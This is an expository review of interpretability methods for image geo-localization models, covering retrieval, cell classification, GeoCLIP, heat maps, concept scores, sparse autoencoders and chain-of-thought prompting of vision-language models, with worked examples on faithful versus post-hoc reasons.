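# Interpretability of image geo-localization models and the use of explicit reasoning for location predictions

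## What a predicted coordinate leaves unexplained

Image geo-localization is the task of working out where a photograph was taken using only what it shows. The answer can be a pair of coordinates, a cell on a map or a place name. Journalists use it to verify news pictures, investigators to reconstruct crime scenes or trace missing people, and archivists to catalogue images that lack location data. How precisely an image can be located depends on what it shows. *Around the World in 80 Timesteps* (Dufour, Picard and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the Eiffel Tower, which a system can locate to within metres, with a featureless beach that could be on almost any coast. A close-up of a kangaroo falls between the two, since it was probably taken in Australia but doesn't show where in the country. An image's locatability is the amount of information it contains about its location.

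People also guess locations from images for fun. The online game GeoGuessr shows a player a random panorama from Google Street View (the street-level photographs that Google's camera cars collect), asks for a marker on a world map, and gives more points the closer the marker is to the true location. Players look for cues, meaning visible features that bear on location. *PlaNet* (Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin, 2016) compared its model with ten well-travelled people over 50 rounds of the game. The people reported looking at signs, vegetation, architecture, the colour of lane markings and the side of the road that traffic used. They also knew that Street View did not cover certain countries, such as China, which is a fact about the game rather than the picture. The model won 28 rounds, with a median error of about 1,130 km against about 2,320 km for the people, who could not pan or zoom. PlaNet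 is a coordinate-only model, meaning that it outputs a location without an explanation.

Players of GeoGuessr and a similar game, Tuxun, keep shared lists of clues. *GeoReasoner* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2024) used more than 3,000 of these clues to train a model that writes reasons for its predictions. The Street View images used in GeoGuessr are harder for researchers to use, because they are expensive and can't be shared. *OpenStreetView-5M* (Astruc, Dufour and colleagues) puts the price at $1,000 for 150,000 images, and instead provides an open dataset of 5.1 million street-level photographs from the crowd-sourced platform Mapillary.

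### How a model arrives at a place

The oldest approach is retrieval. *IM2GPS* (Hays and Efros, 2008) compared a new photograph with more than 6 million geotagged photographs (ones stored with their coordinates) and estimated its location from those that looked most alike. Carnegie Mellon University reported that the method came within 200 km for 16 percent of its test photographs. A user of such a system can inspect the matches, which sometimes explain the estimate, as when the best match shows the same bridge from another angle, but often do not. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon System Estimates Geographic Location of Photos* (2008), the system matched the Sydney Opera House to a hotel in Mississippi and a bridge in London. The user can see that the system treated these structures as similar but has to guess in what respect. The system could not point to clues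 such as clothing or the language on street signs because, as Dr. Dobb's explained in *Estimating Locations in Photos*, the method did not look for them.

Weyand and colleagues turned geo-localization into classification by dividing the Earth's surface into cells and training a network to choose among them. They repeatedly split any cell with more than 10,000 training photographs and discarded cells with fewer than 50. This left 26,263 cells, small in cities and large in sparsely populated areas. For a new photograph, the network assigns each cell a probability and predicts the centre of the most probable one.

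The probabilities across all the cells form a map of the model's uncertainty. For a photograph of a fjord, a coarse version of PlaNet put one peak in Norway and another in New Zealand, whereas a model trained to output a single coordinate would have had to choose one point. The map does not show whether the water, the snow or the shape of the slopes produced the two peaks. The cells also mean little to a reader. In *Interpretable Semantic Photo Geolocation*, Theiner, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2021) objected that the cells' square borders are arbitrary and redrew them along real boundaries such as national borders, rivers and roads, so that a prediction at least corresponds to a named place.

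Vivanco Cepeda, Nayak and Shah (2023), in *GeoCLIP*, did away with both the photo database and the cells. They trained two encoders, networks that turn an input into an embedding (a long list of numbers). One encoder handles photographs and the other handles GPS coordinates. Training on 4.72 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr pulls each photograph's embedding toward that of its own coordinates and pushes it away from the rest. To place a new photograph $I$, GeoCLIP compares it with a gallery of candidate coordinates, 100,000 of them on one benchmark, and returns the best match:

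$$\hat{G} = \arg\max_{G}\; \mathcal{V}(I)\cdot\mathcal{L}(G)$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the image encoder, $\mathcal{L}$ is the location encoder, and the dot product is large when their output vectors align. The user gets a coordinate and, on request, a similarity score for every other point in the gallery. In one respect this exposes less than retrieval did in 2008, because the nearest matches are now coordinates without pictures. GeoCLIP does accept text, and the query "Desert" picks out the world's deserts on a map, so the embeddings link some concepts to places. But the map does not show whether sand influenced where the model placed a particular photograph of dunes.

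Generative models generate the location itself. Dufour and colleagues start from a random point on the globe and move it in small steps toward a location that fits the photograph. During training, they move true locations toward random points, and the network learns the velocity that connects the two. Different starting points can lead to different predicted locations. The same network also gives a probability density for any candidate location. To compute it, one runs the motion backward from that location to a starting point and tracks how much nearby paths spread along the way.

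*X Marks the Spot* (Wei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) runs this process in the space of location embeddings instead of on the sphere, so two similar pine forests on different continents lie close together. For a photograph of a forest track in Québec, the similarity map concentrated on both Québec and southern Scandinavia, and one of the three sampling runs shown ended on the wrong continent. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the conifer forest that both regions share. This explanation is sensible, but people supplied it after looking at the photograph.

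A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. An image encoder turns the photograph into a sequence of embeddings, which a language model uses to write its output one word fragment at a time. The model can therefore write a reasoning chain, the steps from cues to a location, in the same way that it writes the word "Czechia". *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that VLMs have sometimes been more accurate than specialised models. VLMs are also the only family of geo-localization models that names cues in its ordinary output. However, a VLM that returns only a place name is still a coordinate-only model, and when a VLM does write reasons, its answer may not have depended on them, even if the reasons came first.

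### Distances, thresholds and labels

Researchers score a predicted coordinate by its great-circle distance from the true one, the length of the shortest path between the two points along the Earth's surface. For latitudes $\varphi_1, \varphi_2$ and longitudes $\lambda_1, \lambda_2$, the haversine formula gives

$$d = 2R\,\arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\frac{\varphi_2-\varphi_1}{2}+\cos\varphi_1\cos\varphi_2\sin^2\frac{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}{2}}$$

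with $R$, the Earth's radius, at about 6,371 km. A few predictions on the wrong continent can ruin an average distance, so most papers report distance-threshold accuracy, the share of predictions within a set distance of the truth. As Theiner and colleagues write it, for $N$ photographs and a radius $r$,

$$a_r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u\left(d_i < r\right)$$

where $u$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The usual radii are 1, 25, 200, 750 and 2,500 km, which the literature labels street, city, region, country and continent. The labels are loose. A prediction can land in the wrong country and still count as correct at "country" level. Astruc and colleagues add a score modelled on GeoGuessr, $5000\,e^{-d/1492.7}$ with $d$ in kilometres, and also count how often the predicted point falls inside the right country, region or city.

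Precision, recall and F1 are standard measures for labels such as countries. Precision for Germany is the share of photographs placed in Germany that were taken there. Recall is the share of photographs from Germany that the model places there. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$ and is high only when both are high. If a test set has 100 German and 100 Czech photographs, and a model places 95 of the German ones and 40 of the Czech ones in Germany, its recall for Germany is 95%, its precision is 95 out of 135, or 70%, and its F1 is 81%. The same measures can be used to compare a list of stated cues with a reference list.

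Li and colleagues use "recall" differently, to mean the share of questions that a model answers at all. In their comparison, GPT-4V, an early VLM from OpenAI, has a country-level accuracy of 0.89 on the 34% of questions that it did not decline or evade. The resulting F1 of 0.49 depends on this definition of recall, so it is not comparable with F1 scores elsewhere.

### One misplaced road

In an invented example, a photograph shows a rural road in western Czechia with fields, some spruces and a bollard (a short reflective post at the road's edge). A coordinate-only model returns a point in Bavaria, 60 km away. This is a good prediction by the usual measures, since it counts as correct at the 200 km and 750 km thresholds and earns about 4,800 of GeoGuessr's 5,000 points. But the point is in the wrong country, and someone who needs to know the country would want to know why the model got it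 wrong.

If only the two countries are in play, Bayes' rule splits the model's odds into two factors:

$$\frac{P(\text{Germany}\mid \text{image})}{P(\text{Czechia}\mid \text{image})}=\frac{P(\text{image}\mid\text{Germany})}{P(\text{image}\mid\text{Czechia})}\times\frac{P(\text{Germany})}{P(\text{Czechia})}$$

A classifier's preference for Germany over Czechia depends on two factors. The first is how much better the image, as the model represents it, fits Germany. If the classifier has learned the proportions of its training set, the second is the ratio of German to Czech photographs in that set. Quite different values of these factors can produce the same predicted coordinate.

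| What went wrong | Fit of the image, Germany : Czechia | Training photographs, Germany : Czechia | Probability of Germany | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model misread a Czech bollard as a German one | 4 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 80% | A sharper crop of the bollard; more labelled bollards in training |
| The training set is skewed toward Germany | 1 : 2 | 8 : 1 | 80% | Reweighting the two countries |
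| The image barely separates the two countries | 1.04 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 51% | A second photograph; an answer that names both countries |

These cases are indistinguishable from the coordinate alone. A probability map reveals the near tie, because it shows 51% rather than 80%. But it cannot distinguish the misread bollard from the skewed training set, because a trained network outputs only the combined result of the two factors and does not store them separately.

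The remedy for one case does not work for the others. Dividing out the 8:1 skew returns the odds to 1:2 and moves the marker to Czechia, at 67%. This does not help with the misread bollard, because the training set in that case was already balanced. More labelled bollards would not help with a near tie if long grass hides the only bollard in the picture. Such skew is common. Germany has one of the largest national shares of the training images in OpenStreetView-5M, while Czechia's share is too small to get its own label in Astruc and colleagues' chart. Astruc and colleagues deliberately made the test set more even than the training set.

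### The argument for reasons, and its weak point

Theiner and colleagues complained in 2021 that research had pursued only accuracy, and that people find the resulting predictions hard to validate. The complaint has some force because, by their account, people are far worse at this task than the models. Someone can check a landmark by eye, but if the photo shows a field with a hedge, a person who doubts the predicted location has no better guess to offer.

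Li and colleagues argue that a model that predicts a location without showing its reasoning is hard for users to interpret, and that this impedes refinement, whether that means correcting a single prediction or improving the model. The bollard case supports both claims, at least for a person with one photograph and one marker.

Geo-localization models have been getting more accurate for years without anyone explaining their predictions. On OpenStreetView-5M, Wei and colleagues' model places 83.4% of test images in the right country and 24.6% in the right city, compared with 76.2% and 5.4% for Dufour and colleagues' best model. Neither model outputs an explanation. When Wei and colleagues changed only the space in which a smaller version of their model generates locations, from plain coordinates to GeoCLIP's embeddings, city-level accuracy rose from 6.0% to 19.8%. They found this by training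 variants and comparing scores, without needing to know which cues the model used.

Outside knowledge can also correct a predicted location. Vivanco Cepeda and colleagues restricted GeoCLIP's gallery to simulate a user who already knows roughly where a photograph was taken. 37.7% of predictions fell within 25 km of the true location when the continent was known, and 52.1% did when the state was known. A journalist who knows that a photographer never left Czechia can correct the misplaced road in the same way, without knowing about the bollard.

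Even the skewed training set could be detected without explanations, since a labelled test set would show high recall and low precision for Germany and the reverse for Czechia. The remaining argument for explanations is narrower than Li and colleagues' version, but it matters a good deal in practice because it applies to a single photograph whose true location nobody knows. No score can be computed for that photograph, and there may be no outside knowledge to narrow the search. A stated cue at least gives the user something to check, provided that the statement is true in the relevant respects.

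### Grounded, discriminative, faithful

A stated reason can be wrong in different ways, which require different checks. The reason is grounded if the cue it cites is present in the image. A reason that cites a German bollard is ungrounded if the bollard is Czech, or if there is no bollard at all (a hallucinated cue). Anyone can check this by looking at the photograph.

In terms of the formula above, a cue is discriminative if it is more probable in one candidate place than in another. Spruces beside a road may be visible in the picture, but they barely help distinguish Bavaria from Bohemia. Cues that look decisive can also fail. Li and colleagues found that GeoReasoner predicted Paris for replicas of the Eiffel Tower that stand in New York and Hangzhou. To judge whether a cue is discriminative, the user needs to know some geography or look it up.

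A reason is faithful if it influenced the prediction. Checking it against the photograph or an atlas cannot establish this, because faithfulness is a fact about the model. If the model reached the location by other means and then generated reasons to support it, those reasons are a post-hoc rationalization, however sound they look. In the skewed case above, the image fit Czechia better, but the model answered "Germany" because of the proportions of its training set, so a paragraph about German-looking farmhouses would misstate the cause of the prediction.

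An example can pass the first two tests and fail the last. Astruc and colleagues recount that GeoGuessr players recognise Ghana by a piece of duct tape on the roof rack of Google's camera car. Suppose that a VLM has learned the same trick from Street View images. Given a street in Accra, it answers "Ghana" and cites a shop sign with a telephone number that begins +233. The number is there, so the reason is grounded. It is Ghana's country code, so the reason is discriminative. But when someone blurs the number the answer stays the same, and when someone paints out the tape and leaves the number alone, the answer moves to Togo. (The first edit alone would prove little, since a model can rely on several cues at once and do without any one of them.)

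A user who reads the explanation will find nothing wrong with it. But when a tourist photographs the same shop with a phone, with the sign still in view but no car or tape, the model predicts Togo.

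## Heat maps and concept scores for models that give no reasons

Painting out the tape in the Accra photograph works as a test because someone already suspects that the tape influenced the prediction. For most predictions of a coordinate-only model, nobody knows which part of the image to suspect, and a street scene has too many parts to paint out one by one. An attribution map narrows the search by showing, as a heat map, the image regions to which a prediction is most sensitive. Researchers compute it from the model's internal values, so it works for models that output only a coordinate, but someone who can only upload photographs to a commercial service cannot compute most such maps.

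### From gradients to a heat map

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced the most widely used way to make an attribution map. It applies to convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across a picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers combine these grids into a score $y^c$ for each candidate location $c$.

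To explain the score for Germany, one picks a layer, usually the last convolutional one, and computes how much the score would change if each number in its feature maps rose slightly. These rates of change are gradients. Averaging them over the $Z$ positions of feature map $A_k$ gives that map a single weight:

$$\alpha_k^{c}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{k,ij}}$$

A positive weight means that more of the filter's pattern would raise the score for Germany. One then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results position by position, and replaces negative totals with zero, an operation called ReLU:

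$$L^{c}=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^{c}A_k\right)$$

Enlarging the grid $L^c$ to the size of the photograph and colouring it from blue (low) to red (high) produces the heat map.

The Czech road that the model placed in Bavaria can serve as an example, with the grid reduced to four cells. One feature map responds to striped posts and has the value 4 in the bottom right cell, where the bollard stands, and 0 elsewhere. Another responds to a type of roof and has the value 2 in both top cells. If the weights for Germany are 0.5 for posts and −0.5 for roofs, the weighted sum is 2 in the bottom right cell and −1 in each top cell. ReLU turns the negative values into 0, so the heat map has one red spot, on the bollard. It does not show the roofs, which counted against Germany.

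The red spot shows a journalist where to zoom in, which the coordinate alone did not. But the spot would look the same if the bollard were German and the model had identified it correctly. The map also doesn't show whether the model responded to the bollard's reflector, its outline or the mown grass around it. The effect of a skewed training set may not appear on the map at all. If the network has stored its preference for Germany as a constant that it adds to the score, that preference isn't tied to any part of the picture. The map will still have a red area, because researchers usually rescale each map so that its highest value is red.

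*Grad-CAM* found in user studies that its heat maps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one. That result may not hold for geo-localization. Theiner and colleagues point out that research on attribution has concentrated on object recognition, where people can judge whether the highlighted area makes sense. A map for the label "dog" should highlight the dog, but nobody knows in advance which part of a photo should be highlighted for "Bavaria".

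Faget, Lisani and Colom (2026), in *Combi-CAM*, applied Grad-CAM to a published geo-localization network whose image-processing part has 32 successive blocks. The network located an aerial view of Paris with a confidence score of 100%. In the maps for this picture, the Eiffel Tower stood out only from block 22 onward, and the map from the last block, which researchers normally use, highlighted a much broader area. Combi-CAM therefore computes a map for every block, enlarges them all to the size of the photograph and adds them up. The combined map highlights the tower in Paris and the Opera House in a view of Sydney more sharply than ordinary Grad-CAM does.

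They also infer from the larger values in blocks 22 to 29 that these blocks contribute more to the decision than the last block. This does not follow, because the earlier blocks can affect the answer only through the blocks after them, and the size of the values depends partly on the scale of the numbers in each layer. These differences in scale also make the layers with the largest numbers dominate the combined map, whether or not they matter most.

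Their most useful example is an error. The network located the real Eiffel Tower and its Las Vegas replica correctly but placed the Madrid replica in Paris, much as GeoReasoner did with the replicas in New York and Hangzhou. In the Las Vegas photograph, the heat covered both the tower and its surroundings. In the Madrid photograph, it lay mainly on the tower, and Faget and colleagues conclude that the network ignored the context. The map fits equally well with another explanation, that the Madrid buildings may have lowered the score for Paris, but not enough to change the prediction. ReLU would then have removed them from the map, as it removed the roofs above. A map for the Madrid score could help distinguish the two explanations. The comparison with other methods also rests on a few photographs that Faget and colleagues judged by eye.

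### Naming what lies under the heat

The viewer of a heat map has to decide what the red area contains. Theiner and colleagues tried to make both the predicted map cell and the highlighted image region understandable. To define the cells, they looked up the address of every training photograph in OpenStreetMap, a free map database, and removed places with too few photographs. The most specific place left in each address became the photograph's cell, so the model's output is a name such as "la Sagrada Familia, Barcelona, Spain".

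The named cells did not reduce accuracy. On Im2GPS3k, a benchmark of 2,997 photographs, the model placed 12.5% within 1 km and 57.3% within 750 km, compared with 11.5% and 55.7% for the same network with square cells. With a smaller network, the differences were slight and neither type of cell was consistently more accurate.

For the picture, they devised a score called concept influence. A segmentation model labels every pixel as one of 150 classes, such as sky, road or person. An attribution method then ranks the pixels by how much the prediction depends on them. (They used Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients while the picture fades in from a blank one, and averaged the result over five noisy copies of each photograph.) The score for a class $s$ is the share of the $k$ top-ranked pixels that fall on it, divided by the share of the picture that it covers:

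$$ci(s)=\frac{|M_s\cap E_k|\,/\,k}{|M_s|\,/\,(wh)}$$

Here $M_s$ is the set of pixels labelled $s$, $E_k$ is the set of the $k = 1{,}000$ top-ranked pixels, and $wh$ is the number of pixels in the photograph. If a tower covers 10% of a photograph and contains 300 of the 1,000 top pixels, it scores 0.3 / 0.1 = 3. A road that covers 40% and contains 30 of them scores 0.03 / 0.4, or about 0.08. A class would score 1 if the top pixels were scattered at random.

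Theiner and colleagues computed scores on 25,600 Flickr photographs, using a model with square cells, and grouped them by how far the prediction was from the true location. Towers had the highest median score, 1.51, among photographs that the model placed within 25 km.

| Class | Error under 25 km | 25 to 750 km | 750 to 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 1.29 | 1.38 | 1.15 |
| Building | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
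| Mountain | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Window pane | 1.04 | 1.74 | 2.13 |
| Person | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Grass | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Road | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The high score for sky is odd, since skies look much alike everywhere. Theiner and colleagues suspected that the model was responding to outlines against the sky, and tested this by enlarging every labelled region by three pixels to include its border. For photographs placed within 25 km, the score rose by 0.44 for mountains and 0.34 for towers, which supports their explanation, but by only 0.17 for buildings. The three extra pixels raised the mountain score by 40%, so the score is also sensitive to exactly where the segmentation model draws the border.

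The low score for roads is also hard to interpret. GeoGuessr players learn a lot from lane markings, but the segmentation model has one class for the whole road, most of which is blank asphalt. A model that relied heavily on a thin yellow line could still produce a low score for "road". Theiner and colleagues also ignore any class that covers less than 5% of the picture. A roadside bollard almost never covers that much, so the score could not have revealed the misread bollard in the Czech example.

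Many newer models replace convolutions with a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches. At each layer, every patch takes in information from the others in proportions called attention weights. *GeoSEAN* (Syukron, Ekaputra and Widhianingsih, 2026) used these weights to make heat maps for a model that chooses among 11 countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The model starts from CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to match pictures with text. Syukron and colleagues left CLIP's image encoder unchanged and trained a small classifier on its output with a dataset of 4,850 pictures. The classifier got 85.91% of the test pictures right. CLIP alone, which compared each picture with phrases such as "a street scene in Thailand", got 62.45%.

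To make the maps, they average the attention weights within each layer, add the identity matrix to account for the information that bypasses the layer, and rescale each row to sum to 1. Multiplying the resulting matrices $\tilde{A}^{(l)}$ across all $L$ layers,

$$R=\tilde{A}^{(L)}\tilde{A}^{(L-1)}\cdots\tilde{A}^{(1)},$$

gives an estimate of how much each patch fed into the encoder's final summary of the picture. Separately, an object detector draws boxes around people, vehicles and other objects. Syukron and colleagues divide each box's share of the heat by its share of the area, which is the logic of concept influence applied to all the heat instead of the top 1,000 pixels. Umbrellas scored highest, at 1.02. Cars scored 0.93, and people and motorcycles 0.88. These values are so close to 1 that the size of the boxes accounts for nearly all the heat inside them.

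A more basic problem is that the heat maps show CLIP's general summary of a street scene and do not use the trained classifier. If someone shuffled the country names and retrained the classifier, its predictions would change but every heat map would stay the same. Syukron and colleagues acknowledge that their maps are not specific to the predicted country and that the overlap with objects is not causal evidence.

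They may also miss a shortcut in the data. Of the 500 pictures of Singapore, 449 come from a GeoGuessr-style collection, while those of Brunei and Timor-Leste come mostly from other street-level imagery and none are from that collection. All three are among the five countries that the classifier recognises most reliably. Syukron and colleagues removed the source from the file names, but a classifier could still learn to recognise each source by properties such as sharpness or lens distortion. Object detectors don't mark these properties because they are spread over the whole picture.

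In *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) made heat maps for GeoCLIP that do depend on the location. They cite evidence that Grad-CAM often highlights the background in CLIP-family models, so they used CLIP Surgery, which alters the encoder's internal computation while making the map. The maps show which parts of a photograph match the embedding of a given place. They highlighted landmarks, terrain and lettering, and in some photographs distinctive lamp posts or trees. CLIP Surgery normally subtracts the response to an empty text as noise. Locations have no equivalent of an empty text, so Betti and colleagues used the North Pole, where few training photographs were taken, a choice they call a heuristic. They sorted the maps into types by eye.

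### Masking the evidence

If the red area of a heat map matters, hiding it should damage the prediction more than hiding something else. Durrieu, Muller and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models*, using a convolutional network that chooses between France, India and Japan. They trained it on about 100,000 photographs from OpenStreetView-5M, and it reached 87.42% accuracy on the test set. For the masking experiments, they used 600 photographs, 200 from each country, of which the network placed 86.3% correctly.

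Durrieu and colleagues first compute an attribution map and keep its hottest pixels. A segmentation model then divides the picture into unlabelled, object-like pieces. Each piece's score is the geometric mean of three ratings: the fraction of it that overlaps the hot pixels, its average heat, and the heat at its centre. For example, a piece with ratings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 scores $\sqrt[3]{0.9\times0.6\times0.4}=0.6$. A piece with no heat at its centre scores 0, even if its edges are hot. They discard low-scoring pieces and near-duplicates and crop a slightly padded rectangle around each of the rest. The crops contain vehicles, walls, street signs and road markings, along with some shapeless fragments.

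The deletion test masks these crops and measures how far accuracy falls, while the insertion test masks everything else and measures how much accuracy remains. Covering any part of a picture can lower accuracy, so for comparison Durrieu and colleagues repeated each test ten times per photograph with randomly placed crops of similar size and coverage, and averaged the results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gets 518 of the 600 photographs right. Masking the selected crops reduces this to 390, a loss of 128. Masking random crops reduces it to 480 on average, a loss of 38. Masking almost anywhere would do about that much harm, so the remaining 90 photographs, or 15 percentage points, measure the effect of using the heat map to choose the crops. In the insertion test, the floor is about 33%, the accuracy of guessing among three equally common countries.

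Durrieu and colleagues compared four attribution methods and three segmentation models, and the selected crops beat the random ones on both tests in every configuration they tried. The segmentation model SAM2 did poorly on deletion, probably because it produced few pieces and so hid less of the picture. Its successor, SAM3, which was prompted with about 200 concepts from a GeoGuessr guidebook, produced many more pieces and did better. Since a bigger drop can come from hiding more of the picture, only a comparison with random crops of the same coverage can be used to judge the quality of the map.

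This is stronger evidence than a heat map that looks sensible, because it comes from changing the input and observing the output. However, a street with blank rectangles in it is unlike anything in the training set, so the rectangles themselves may affect the network's answer. If the network labeled most badly damaged pictures "India", the masked photographs from France and Japan would count as losses regardless of what the masks covered. The insertion test is worse in this respect, since it leaves only a few small patches of the original picture.

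Random crops control for only part of this, because many of them land on sky or asphalt, while the selected ones land on objects. Conspicuous objects chosen without the heat map might also beat random crops, so masking those objects would be a fairer comparison. On a workshop poster about the study, Durrieu and colleagues list its limitations, including the lack of stronger baselines, the small number of countries and the restriction to convolutional networks.

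Even a large drop does not show which property of the hidden object mattered. Hiding a car removes its make, its number plate and the side of the road it is on. Any of these could have distinguished the countries. For example, France drives on the right, while India and Japan drive on the left. Testing whether the plate mattered would require changing only the plate, and a cue that a VLM names needs the same kind of test. A small drop also proves little, as with the blurred telephone number in Accra.

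### Concepts inside the model

In *Towards Interpretable Geo-localization*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a list of concepts, such as "tropical climate", "mountain" and "cathedral", into a model instead of inspecting a finished one. They started from GeoCLIP, which matches the embedding of a photograph with the embeddings of coordinates. They drew the list from Wikipedia and geographic databases, extended it with GPT-4 and trimmed it by hand.

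CLIP's text encoder turns each of the $k$ concepts into an embedding, and these embeddings form the columns of a matrix $E$. Training adds an adjustable offset $\Delta$ to it. A location embedding $x_{\text{loc}}$ then becomes a list of $k$ concept scores through multiplication by the adjusted matrix, while a small network $f$ converts the photograph's embedding $x_{\text{img}}$ into a list of the same length:

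$$B=E+\Delta,\qquad z_{\text{loc}}=x_{\text{loc}}^{\top}B,\qquad z_{\text{img}}=f(x_{\text{img}})$$

Training matches photographs' lists with locations' lists in the same way that GeoCLIP matches their embeddings. A second term in the training objective brings the two kinds of list closer together overall. Jia and colleagues' formula for this term simplifies to $\lVert\bar z_{\text{img}}-\bar z_{\text{loc}}\rVert^2/\sigma^2$, where the bars denote averages over a batch and $\sigma$ is a constant, so the term compares only the average photograph list with the average location list.

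On Im2GPS3k, the new model placed 13.2% of photographs within 1 km, against 10.8% for GeoCLIP, a gain of 2.4 points or about 72 photographs. The gain was 2.9 points at 25 km and 0.3 points at 2,500 km. Jia and colleagues ran the comparison with 5% of the usual training set, so it does not show whether the concepts would still help a model trained on the full set.

Some of the gain may have little to do with geography. When Jia and colleagues replaced their list of geographic concepts with a general-purpose one, the model still reached 11.88% at 1 km, about 1.1 points above GeoCLIP, although it fell below GeoCLIP at 750 and 2,500 km. The geographic list was better at every distance. They did not test a list of random directions in place of words, which would show how much the meaning of the concepts contributes.

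The concepts correspond to real geography. Across the US states, the similarity between location embeddings and the word "forest" correlated at 0.65 with forest cover, compared with 0.35 for GeoCLIP. The scores are harder to interpret for a single photograph. Neither part of the training objective depends on whether a photograph that scores high on "windmill" contains one. The photograph's scores only have to match those of its location, so a picture of a Dutch canal could score high on "windmill" because of where it was taken. The offset $\Delta$ can also move the direction labelled "windmill" away from the word's original meaning.

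This difficulty appears in one of Jia and colleagues' own examples, a correctly classified view of Hong Kong whose highlighted concepts include "skyscraper" and "typhoon". The picture shows skyscrapers, but "typhoon" describes the region's climate. Jia and colleagues count it as consistent with the city's weather, which makes it plausible and perhaps discriminative, but not grounded. The concept contributions also come from a second classifier, which they trained on the photograph embeddings to predict countries. The contributions therefore explain that classifier's choice of Hong Kong, not the coordinate the main model would return. Jia and colleagues say that the main model's own concept scores do not directly indicate causal influence.

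### Features without a fixed list

A concept that is missing from the list of concepts cannot appear in the explanation. Sparse autoencoders avoid this restriction by learning their own features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns an embedding into a list of numbers at least as long as the embedding, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the embedding from that list. Because so few numbers are nonzero at once, researchers hope that each will represent one recognisable thing, which people then have to identify.

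Betti and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on three location encoders, including GeoCLIP's. For Climplicit, an encoder trained on climate data, one feature was active in the Amazon rainforest and another in the Australian deserts. A third feature responded to both a wedding canopy and a dance scene in the Middle East, so it corresponded to a region more than a visual concept. GeoCLIP's embeddings were the hardest to reconstruct. The features recovered 52% of their variation across random points on land and 65% across places that people photograph, compared with over 90% on both sets for the other two encoders.

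These features describe what GeoCLIP has stored about places. They cannot explain a particular prediction because the location encoder receives coordinates, not photographs. GeoCLIP's map for the query "Desert" has the same limit.

Features that look meaningful may not reflect much learning either. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) uses embeddings of satellite pixels to compare ordinary sparse autoencoders with one whose dictionary, the set of patterns from which it rebuilds the embedding, was random and fixed. In one dataset, 88% of the learned features matched at most one of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, and most matched none. A typical dimension of the raw embedding matched 12. The autoencoder with the random dictionary produced similarly selective features, so the selectivity came from allowing only a few features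 to be active.

The learned dictionaries were clearly better only at reconstruction, leaving an eighth as much of the variation unexplained. The autoencoder's reconstructions were worst for GeoCLIP, the only one of the three encoders Betti and colleagues studied that was built to locate photographs.

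## Eliciting reasons by prompting and by training on human clues

A VLM writes text, so the simplest way to learn which cues it relied on is to ask it. The order in which the prompt asks for the cues and the country matters, because each word fragment a VLM writes can depend on the photograph, the prompt and everything written so far. If the prompt asks for the cues first, they can affect the choice of country, though they may not. If it asks for the country first, the reasons that follow cannot have affected that choice, so they are a post-hoc rationalization.

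### Asking for cues before the answer

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write intermediate steps before its answer, often just by telling it to think step by step. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Geolocation with Real Human Gameplay Data*, wrote a more specific version called GeoCoT. The first three of its five questions cover natural features such as vegetation and soil; landmarks, buildings and writing; and road features such as bollards, licence plates and the side of the road traffic drives on. The other two cover street furniture such as fire hydrants, and small details such as paving patterns and clothing. All five are in a single prompt, which ends with a request for the continent, country and city.

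The example answer in the prompt mistakenly lists "right-side traffic" among the signs that a photograph shows Thailand, where people drive on the left. A VLM that followed the example closely would misjudge photographs of Thai streets.

Song and colleagues tested GeoCoT on GeoComp, a dataset from an online guessing game that they launched in 2022. By the end of 2024, about 740,000 users had made 25 million guesses. The test set has 500 street views of medium difficulty, on which players averaged about 3,000 of the 5,000 possible points. Song and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o three different prompts.

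| Prompt given to GPT-4o | Right city | Right country | Right continent | Within 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 9.2% | 61.5% | 80.7% | 67.8% |
| General step-by-step instruction | 9.4% | 62.3% | 81.9% | 70.1% |
| GeoCoT | 11.8% | 64.0% | 86.2% | 71.1% |

The general instruction made almost no difference to the city and country results. GeoCoT did better, but the improvement of "up to 25%" that Song and colleagues report is the relative gain from 9.4% to 11.8%, a difference of 12 photographs out of 500. Another published share, 61.5%, does not correspond to a whole number of photographs, so the shares may be averages over several runs or leave out some answers. On Im2GPS3k, the share within 750 km rose from 66% with the plain request to 69% with the general instruction and 74% with GeoCoT.

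These figures do not compare answers with and without reasons, because GPT-4o also wrote reasons in response to the plain request. Song and colleagues scored those reasons alongside the others. GeoCoT also differs from the other prompts by telling the model what to look for. A model told to check the bollards may answer better even if it never writes about them. Separating the effect of this guidance from the effect of writing reasons would require giving GPT-4o the same five questions and asking for only the location.

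GeoCoT's reasons were also closer to the reference explanations that three gaming enthusiasts wrote for the 500 photographs. However, *GeoRC* (2026), a benchmark of expert reasoning, argues that some of these explanations contain remarks that do not help distinguish one place from another.

Waheed, Ferrarini and colleagues (2025), in *Image-based Geo-localization for Robotics*, come closer to comparing answers given with and without reasoning. They studied how robots that lose track of their position could recover it from a camera image. They wrote five one-sentence requests, such as "Give me the geo-coordinates only", and five wordings of a longer prompt that leads the model through smaller tasks before it gives coordinates. On photographs from the IM2GPS test set, all three VLMs they tested were generally more accurate with the longer prompts, though accuracy also varied with the wording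 within each format.

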